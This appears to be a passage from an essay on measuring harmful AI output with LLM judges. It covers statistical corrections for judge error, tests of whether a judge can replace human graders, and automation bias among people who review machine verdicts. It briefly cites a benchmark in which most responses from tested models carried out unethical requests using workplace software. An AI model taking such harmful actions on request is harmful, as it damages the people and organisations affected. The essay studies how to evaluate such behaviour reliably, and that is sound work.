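Human graders could instead check 250 flagged and 250 unflagged answers. They would find about 95 unsafe answers among the flagged ones and usually none or one among the rest. Because flagged answers are overrepresented in this sample, the raw share of unsafe answers, 19%, would greatly overstate the share among all answers. For the same reason, the judge would seem to catch at least 99% of unsafe answers.

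Weighting solves both problems. The judge flagged 474 answers and left 9,526 unflagged, so each flagged answer in the sample stands for about 1.9 answers and each unflagged one for about 38. With no unsafe answers among the 250 unflagged ones in the sample, the estimate is 1.8%. One unsafe answer among them would raise the estimate to 2.2%. Even with none found, up to about 1.2% of the unflagged answers could still be unsafe.

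*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) used this method in a test of whether 30 models would carry out unethical requests with workplace software. Of the 16,822 responses in which a model took a substantive action, the LLM judge labelled 94.76% harmful. One of the researchers, a native Portuguese speaker, labelled 83 Portuguese responses drawn from each of the judge's four categories, without knowing which model had written them. The judge and the researcher agreed well, with a kappa of 0.78, but after weighting, the harmful share fell to 82.53%, with a 95% interval from 69% to 93%.

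Three responses account for most of that drop. The judge's largest category contained 86% of all responses, and the researcher rated three of the 24 sampled from it as harmless. Those three lowered the total by almost 11 percentage points, so the published correction would have been noticeably smaller if the researcher had rated one of them differently.

Evaluators can also use a risk score to choose which items people grade. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a score from another system affects an item's chance of entering the sample but never its label. An item with ten times the usual chance of selection counts a tenth as much in the estimate. If the scoring system misses different things than the automated judge does, human graders may find harms that the judge missed.

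For still rarer harms, the test may contain no examples. According to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), reliably estimating the probability of an event that occurs once in 100,000 answers may take about a million answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) therefore generates answers with a less safe model and gives less weight to those that model is especially prone to produce. A judge still has to recognise the harm, so its errors still affect the estimate.

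### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's average directly and doesn't require separate figures for sensitivity and specificity. It also works for scores on a scale. The steps are:

1. The judge scores every answer, and the evaluator takes the average.
2. People grade a random sample of the same answers.
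3. The evaluator subtracts the judge's score from the human score for each answer in the sample, and averages the differences.
4. The evaluator adds this average difference to the judge's overall average.

In the invented test, people might find ten unsafe answers in a random sample of 500 (2.0%) where the judge flagged 24 (4.8%). The judge's rate on the sample is 2.8 percentage points higher than the human rate, so subtracting 2.8 points from the judge's overall rate of 4.74% gives a corrected rate of 1.94%.

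But the human labels alone already gave an estimate of 2.0%, so the judge's 10,000 grades are worth including only if they make that estimate more precise. The basic method is more precise than human labels alone if the differences between the human and judge grades vary less than the human labels do. For rare harms, this roughly means that the judge must disagree with people less often than answers are unsafe. The judge in the example disagrees on 3.1% of answers, while only 2% are unsafe, so including its grades makes the estimate less precise.

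A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge less weight. In the notation of Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, the estimate is

human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best λ for the invented judge is slightly below 0.4. The table compares the methods for that judge, with 10,000 answers and 500 human labels. The last column shows the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance.

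| Method | Average result (true rate 2%) | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 4.74% | 0.2 |
| Human labels alone, random sample | 2% | 0.6 |
| Rogan-Gladen, random sample | 2% | 0.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference, plain | 2% | 0.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 2% | 0.5 |
| 250 flagged and 250 unflagged answers, weighted | 2% | 0.3 |

Using the automated judge alone gives the most precise estimates, but it is the only method whose estimates are wrong on average. Two of the corrections are less precise than using the human grades alone. This judge is most useful for deciding which answers people should read.

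Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of human labels that a corrected estimate is worth:

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

People grade n of the N answers, and ρ is the correlation between their grades and the judge's. For the invented judge, ρ² is 0.33, so combining 500 human labels with the judge's grades gives an estimate about as precise as 730 human labels alone would. Arawjo concludes from simulations that a judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4, which makes the effective sample size about one and a half times as large, and not worth using if ρ² is below 0.2. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or condition, which may be enough for common errors but not for rare harms.

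The Rogan-Gladen correction beats human labels alone only if the automated judge is accurate enough. According to a formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 0.85 on both if half the answers are unsafe, and about 0.98 if 2% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

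Automated scores can need correction even when the judge agrees well with people. Arawjo simulated comparisons between groups that did not differ. On rating scales, uncorrected judge scores produced the most false findings when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. For yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but at a kappa of 0.81 about 37% of tests still found a difference, instead of the intended 5%. A consistent judge with a slight bias towards one model can produce a statistically significant difference where none exists.

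### When the experts are wrong or disagree

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. If the experts in the invented test wrongly marked 1% of the safe answers unsafe, they would report a rate of about 3%, and every correction in the table would move the judge's figure towards 3%. The evaluator could not detect this error from the numbers. If the judge was right where the experts were wrong, correction would make its figure less accurate.

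Disagreement between experts causes a similar problem. Lee, Zeng and colleagues assume that the experts agree or settle their differences by a set procedure. If they don't, the corrected rate depends on whose labels the evaluator uses. In Jin and colleagues' study of chemical and biological risk, correcting the judge to match the strictest expert would give a different result from correcting it to match either of the others. The usual confidence interval doesn't account for this disagreement. In *Lumen-bench*, the interval from 69% to 93% reflects the small number of labels but not what a second person would have decided. Evaluators could have several experts grade the sample and publish a corrected rate for each expert.

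### When the sample doesn't resemble the test

Prediction-powered inference assumes that people graded a random sample of the answers being evaluated. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) observes that most applications to AI evaluation assume evaluators choose what to label without regard to earlier results. Reviewers break this assumption when they find one harmful answer and then search for similar ones, although a safety team may want them to do this. Answers found this way belong outside the validation sample unless the analysis accounts for how they were chosen. Developers also can't use the sample to improve the automated judge's instructions, since the judge would then do better on those answers than on the rest.

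The Rogan-Gladen correction still works when the rate of harmful answers differs between the model used to measure the judge's errors and the model being tested, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose the invented judge grades a new model whose true rate of harmful answers is 10%. It flags 11.7% of the answers, and the formula correctly gives 10%. Subtracting the average difference of 2.74 points measured on the first model would give 9.0%, because that difference depends on how common harm is.

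A grader's sensitivity and specificity may change when it grades material unlike the human-graded sample. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), researchers applied the correction to a classifier that compared points made by different reviewers of scientific papers. They measured its error rates on a set built around AI reviews and also used those rates for pairs of human reviews. They assumed the rates would be the same for both, which they call plausible but untested. In safety testing, the rates could change with a new model because it may phrase its answers differently, and judges react to wording such as apologies.

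Fiedler shows that this can go badly wrong. The study compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with an answer key, so the true result was known. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate.

| Method, with Mistral Large as the judge | Estimated advantage of Gemma, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
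| PPI++, separate human labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong estimate much worse and gave an interval that excluded the true value. The judge was much better at grading Qwen than Gemma. Fiedler measures this with Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 0 for a judge no better than chance. J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Because the Rogan-Gladen formula divides by J, a small J magnifies any mismatch. PPI++ at least got the direction of the difference right, but it exaggerated the size.

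Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two values, before using one correction for both. This comparison requires some human labels for every new model, so a developer can't validate a judge once and rely on it for later releases. For this reason, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen are right to have experts grade some answers from each new system.

### Deciding whether a judge may replace people

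*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether an LLM judge can fully replace human graders on a task. The test needs at least three human graders and usually 50 to 100 items. It sets aside one grader at a time and checks, for each item, whether the judge or that grader agrees better with the others. The judge beats that grader if it agrees better significantly more often than the grader does, after an allowance for the judge's lower cost. It passes the test if it beats at least half of the graders.

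Calderon and colleagues tried this on ten tasks, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some form of instructions. The results varied within tasks. When models assessed the emotional support chatbots gave queer teenagers, all passed on sensitivity to the user, but all failed on four of the ten aspects.

The allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost more. The test is therefore most lenient towards the judge where human grades are probably most valuable. That may suit a researcher with a small budget, but a regulator assessing a weapons test would have reason to set the allowance near zero.

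A useless judge can also pass the basic version when harm is rare. If three experts agree that two of 100 answers are unsafe, a judge that marks everything safe matches them on the other 98 and passes easily. Calderon and colleagues suggest a variant for such unbalanced labels.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces one human label per item with the judge's and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha falls. In the example with 100 answers, the useless judge would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.5 and fail. By default, the test lets disagreement grow by a tenth, so if the human graders' alpha is 0.80, the mixed panel's may fall to 0.78. Unlike the earlier test, it doesn't require the same people to grade every item. Across 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations, and in 95 with the best instructions for each. Omar and colleagues advise against using the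 test if the human graders' alpha is below 0.2, because there is then too little agreement for a judge to preserve.

Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing in advance how large a difference between human and automated scores would matter in practice. If the whole interval for the estimated difference lies below that size, the evaluator can treat the two as equivalent. This test is stricter than checking that the difference is not statistically significant, which is easy to satisfy with a small sample.

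These tests measure a judge's agreement with people on individual items and allow some loss, so a judge that passes may still give a biased total. A judge may also be worth running even if it fails. The invented judge flags more harmless answers than harmful ones, but using it to choose which 500 answers people read cuts the standard error roughly in half.

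## When people check machine verdicts: gains in accuracy and mere endorsement

Often, an LLM judge grades every answer, and a person then looks over the grades and signs off on the result. The developer can call the result human-reviewed, and audiences tend to accept a process more readily when it includes a person. But the review makes the result more accurate only if the person corrects wrong grades or finds out how often the judge errs. Otherwise, the person has merely endorsed the result.

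### Why reviewers can make good grades worse

A reviewer can leave a wrong grade in place or overturn a right one. Suppose the judge grades a share a of the answers correctly, and the reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong grades but spoils a share s of the right ones. The share of correct grades after the review is

a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × c

Review improves accuracy only if (1 − a) × c is larger than a × s. The invented judge from the section on correcting scores made 314 errors in 10,000 grades. A reviewer who corrects half of them fixes 157 grades. If the same reviewer wrongly overturns 2% of the 9,686 correct grades, that adds 194 errors, so the grades end up less accurate than before. A less accurate judge is easier to improve on. If the judge is right only 70% of the time, a reviewer who corrects half the errors could overturn up to 21% of the correct grades without lowering accuracy.

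This arithmetic gives equal weight to a missed danger and a false alarm. In a weapons test, finding ten dangerous answers that the judge had passed might well justify 200 false alarms.

Experimental results mostly fit the arithmetic. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as a reviewer of automated grades does. The table gives the effects in Hedges' g, which, like Cohen's d, measures a difference in standard deviations.

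| People and AI together, compared with | Effect |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 |

One study in the analysis used the same design for several tasks. People classified images of birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the machine.

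A developer can therefore truthfully report that people grade better with a judge's help, even though the judge alone would have graded better than they did. When the judge has already graded a test, the relevant comparison is between people helped by the judge and the judge alone.

The pattern has persisted with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found that people with AI did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (−0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. Results also varied widely. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, though this may reflect other differences between the experiments. AI agents selected the studies and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each step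 and call this a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability, a more informative description than "human-reviewed".

### Seeing the machine's label first

Automation bias is a reviewer's tendency to accept a machine's verdict without enough checking. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of this bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for their decisions.

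Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a model's suggestions change people's labels. They recruited 410 crowd workers to identify themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, in excerpts from community conversations. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. The labels from workers who saw no suggestions included 40% of those GPT-4 had given the same excerpts, compared with 81% to 87% when workers saw GPT-4's labels first.

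Evaluating GPT-4 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions made it look much better than it was. The same output had an F1 score of 0.79 against those labels but only 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone. A developer who validates a judge with experts who can see its grades may publish a similarly inflated figure, and a reader who knows only the agreement statistic can't tell that it's inflated.

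At least some of the workers must have moved towards the model whose suggestions they happened to see, not towards a common truth. Workers who saw suggestions from another model, Llama, moved just as close to Llama's labels (0.79), although the two models agreed with each other at only 0.62. The suggestions might also have helped some workers find the right labels, since these themes are a matter of interpretation.

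Agreement among the workers also rose. All five confirmed 8% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without suggestions, and 38% when the interface had already highlighted the labels. Evaluators usually take agreement between graders as a sign of reliability, but much of the agreement here came from seeing the same suggestions. The workers who saw suggestions also felt more confident, but they were no faster.

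Experts are susceptible as well. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four policy experts assign topics to interviews about AI policy in India. Experts working alone chose 44% of the labels GPT-4 had assigned, while experts who saw those labels chose 71% of them and worked more than twice as fast. These figures are rough because the study used only four experts and four interviews.

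An earlier stage of that study, in which the experts drew up the list of topics, is more worrying for safety tests. Those who started from GPT-4's list mostly merged or deleted its topics and seldom added new ones. GPT-4 had missed five of the 20 topics on the final list, including policing and surveillance, and the experts who worked without its suggestions were the ones who had considered these five important. Similarly, a reviewer who checks only the answers a judge has flagged can remove false alarms but will not find a harm that the judge missed.

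Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check carbon emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when rejecting one took the extra effort of supplying the right figure. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, so a company that picks reviewers who are enthusiastic about its product may miss more errors.

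Doing more research doesn't necessarily help non-experts check a machine's answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and let them check its answers online. Afterwards, the participants were more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. In a separate experiment, people who first read arguments for both possible answers did better where GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall.

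### Reviewers who distrust good verdicts

Reviewers also err in the other direction. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how the general public and people at West Point, the US military academy, used advice from an AI system. The rate of automation bias, or following wrong advice, was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% at West Point, while the rate of algorithm aversion was about 45% in both groups. The experiment could not detect people who overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, which is the error that matters most when an automated judge passes a dangerous answer.

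Judges in court seem to resist algorithms as well. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who receive risk scores for defendants, concludes that the scores have at most a very modest effect on decisions. In one study it discusses, the effect shrank over time.

Overconfidence is one reason people rely too little on an AI system's advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) found this among participants who overrated their own performance in an experiment where 249 people solved logic problems. A tutorial that showed participants their mistakes helped these people, but it made those who had underrated themselves worse at deciding when to rely on the AI, possibly because they now thought they were better than it. A developer should therefore test reviewers on answers with known grades instead of asking them how competent they feel.

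### Where review did add accuracy

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found a way for people to improve on an AI fact-checker that was more accurate than they were. They built the system at Google DeepMind to check sentences written by the company's Gemini models. It judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. Several crowd workers also judged each of the 1,918 sentences, and their majority vote set the human verdict.

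The AI was right 87.7% of the time and the crowd 80.6%, so having people overrule the AI everywhere would have lowered accuracy. But on the 280 sentences (15% of the material) where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the crowd 71.3%. Using the crowd's verdicts for those sentences alone raised total accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%.

But the figures imply that the AI was wrong about 236 sentences and confident about roughly 125 of those, so a person who sees only the doubtful cases would miss more than half of its errors. In a safety test, an answer that the judge confidently and wrongly passes could be the most dangerous kind, so reviewers also need a random sample of the answers the judge was confident about.

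Reviewers' accuracy also depended on what they saw. For the doubtful sentences, Jain and colleagues showed some workers the AI's verdict and reasoning. These workers did much better when the AI was right but significantly worse when it was wrong, with no overall improvement. Workers who saw only the AI's search results and quotations from websites did better when it was right (79.3% instead of 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong. With several such workers per sentence, total accuracy reached 91.3%.

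As the workers gained practice, their accuracy on individual verdicts without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence then no longer improved their verdicts on the doubtful sentences, and showing them the AI's full output made them less accurate. An evaluator who finds a good way to present a judge's evidence has to retest it as the reviewers improve.

A review can be useful without changing any grades. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), a study of weaknesses in models' safeguards, two safety experts graded 270 answers that an automated judge had also graded. The judge had passed 26 answers that the experts considered harmful and flagged 10 they considered safe. The researchers therefore describe their published rates of successful attacks as lower bounds.

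The study reports that the judge misses one violation in ten, but the 26 missed answers are 9.6% of all 270 answers, harmful or not. The other published figures imply that about 195 answers were harmful, so the judge missed about 13% of those.

### Rules that require a person

Governments often respond to doubts about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

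Green first objects that people can't do what these policies expect of them. An agency can satisfy a ban on purely automated decisions by having someone approve whatever the machine recommends. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were, and American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants. The policies that demand meaningful oversight don't define it, and the usual remedies, such as explanations and training, have not reliably worked.

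The second objection is that if oversight doesn't catch errors, requiring it makes a flawed algorithm acceptable without making it better. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing because they could overrule it, and upheld one sentence on the grounds that the score hadn't affected it. Green points out that a score that isn't allowed to change any decision has no purpose.

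Human oversight also shifts blame onto the people who check the machine's output. After a faulty match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief and the companies behind the facial recognition system blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A developer could similarly blame a missed danger on the contractor who approved the automated judge's grades, even though the developer chose the judge and set the contractor's deadline.

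Green makes a strong case against rules that assume oversight works, but doesn't show that people can't review safety tests. A microbiologist who checks a grade has the whole answer and can look up whether the recipe would work, whereas a judge who overrules a risk score has to predict what a defendant will do. The experiments with birds and with doubtful sentences show that people can improve accuracy when they have knowledge the machine lacks about the cases they receive. Green accepts that better designs may help, including asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's.

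Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, must remain aware of automation bias and be able to disregard, override or reverse the output. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns these requirements into questions for companies and adds practical ones, such as how a company logs reversals. The power to override is clearly necessary, but awareness may achieve less, since Green cites evidence that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

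### What useful review requires

A reviewer needs to grade the answers under review more accurately than the automated judge does. A biology test probably needs biologists, since RAND's non-experts at best roughly matched GPT-4.1. A policy lawyer may be the right expert on whether an answer breaks the usage policy but have nothing to add on whether a protocol would produce a toxin.

Reviewers should also record their own grade before they see the judge's. For *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), a safety benchmark, three experts saw the request, the conversation, the answer and a definition of the harm, but not the judge's output or one another's labels. The researchers reviewed disagreements only after all three had recorded their labels.

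*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) argues that grading long answers from scratch is exhausting and inconsistent, while correcting a machine's proposals leads to rubber-stamping. In Dietz's prototype, people read some of the answers and note what a good answer must contain or avoid. A language model helps phrase each point as a question and checks every answer against it, but may not add points of its own. For a weapons test, experts could list the steps that would make a protocol usable, and the model could look for each one. Every criterion would then come from a person, though people would still have to check whether the model finds the steps reliably. Dietz describes the design but does not measure whether it produces more accurate grades.

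Readers of a report can easily check whether its reviewers had enough time. RAND's non-experts needed about five minutes per biology answer. At that pace, one person would need 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks, to review 10,000 answers. Someone who reviewed them all in a 40-hour week would have spent about 14 seconds on each. A developer with limited expert time does better to have experts review the doubtful and high-stakes answers, along with a random sample of the rest.

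The reviewer's grade must also be able to change the published result, and disagreeing should take no more work than agreeing. Many organisations require a written reason for every override but none for an approval. Beck and colleagues' experiment suggests that this discourages corrections. Asking for a short reason in both cases would keep a record of reviewers' reasons without making it more work to disagree.

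Outsiders who have a complete record of the reviewer's first grade, the judge's grade and the final grade can compare the number of overrides with the number they would expect. If a judge misgrades 3% of answers, a reviewer who checks 1,000 random answers should overturn around 30 grades. A number near zero suggests that the reviewer is merely endorsing the judge's grades, unless other evidence shows that the judge hardly ever errs. A high override rate does not prove that the review is good, because people in Weitzner's model overrule a better algorithm to look skilled. Developers could test the reviewer directly by inserting some answers with deliberately wrong grades and publishing how many the reviewer caught.

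Reviewers are also likely to merely endorse machine verdicts when they lack the expertise the questions require, or when they see only a summary. They may notice an implausible total in a summary, but they can't identify wrong grades because it doesn't include the answers.

### Two reports with the same label

Suppose two developers test the same model with the invented judge. The judge flags 4.74% of 10,000 biology answers as unsafe, while the true rate is 2%. Both developers publish a "human-reviewed" result, one after review by experts and the other after review by a manager.

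| What a reader would need to know | Experts' review | Manager's review |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviewed the grades? | Three microbiologists from outside the company | A product manager |
| What did they read? | 500 complete answers | A two-page summary and 100 complete answers |
| How did the developer choose the answers? | 250 at random from those the judge flagged, 250 from the rest | At random |
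| Did they see the judge's grades first? | No | Yes, with its reasons |
| How long did they take? | About 42 hours each | One afternoon |
| Could they change the result? | Yes, their majority grade was final and the developer had to recalculate the rate | They could add comments |
| How many grades did they overturn? | 156 | None |
| What unsafe rate did the developer publish? | 2.2%, with the judge's 4.74% beside it | 4.74% |

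The experts overturned 155 false alarms and found one dangerous answer that the judge had passed. The developer then weighted the two groups of answers to get 2.2%.

With this judge, there is only about a 4% chance that 100 random answers contain no wrong grade, so the manager almost certainly approved some errors. A reader who knew only that the manager had confirmed all 100 grades might take that as strong evidence that the judge is accurate.

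In this example, endorsement makes the model look more dangerous than it is. With a lenient judge, like the one that overrated models' resistance to chemical and biological misuse, the same review would have made the model look safer than it is. The manager's review doesn't reduce either error, and readers can't tell from the label which one they face.

Publishing the items in the table would take little effort and reveal no dangerous details. A reader who can ask only three questions should probably ask whether the reviewers were experts in the subject, whether they graded before seeing the judge's verdict, and how many grades they reviewed and how many they changed.

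### Whether acceptance is worth having anyway

A defender of the manager's signature could reply that legitimacy matters apart from accuracy, because a finding that nobody accepts has no effect. If an automated judge correctly warns that a model helps with weapons, the warning protects no one if the regulator dismisses it as a machine's opinion. In the fictional bank experiment, auditors acted less on evidence from an AI system than on the same evidence from people. When the system is right, a signature that closes this gap leads to a better decision, even though it doesn't make the grade more accurate.

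A human signature adds as much weight to a wrong finding as to a right one. It helps only to the extent that the automated judge was already right, and an endorsement provides no information about that. Mistakes are also harder to catch when the finding is reassuring. If people believe a false warning, a useful product may be delayed, but the developer has a reason to look again and may find the error, whereas a false reassurance that people believe gives everyone a reason to stop looking. Developers gain more when people believe reassurances, so they have more reason to add signatures to those.

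The reply is more persuasive when the signature claims less. A senior manager could take responsibility for the grades while stating that an LLM judge assigned them and that no person reread them. Readers would probably trust this statement less than "human-reviewed", but the developer would not have earned the extra trust.

Green proposes a similar test for governments. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to publish evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public would have to approve the plan. A regulator could ask for similar evidence from a developer that wants credit for human review, beginning with how many deliberately planted wrong grades its reviewers catch.
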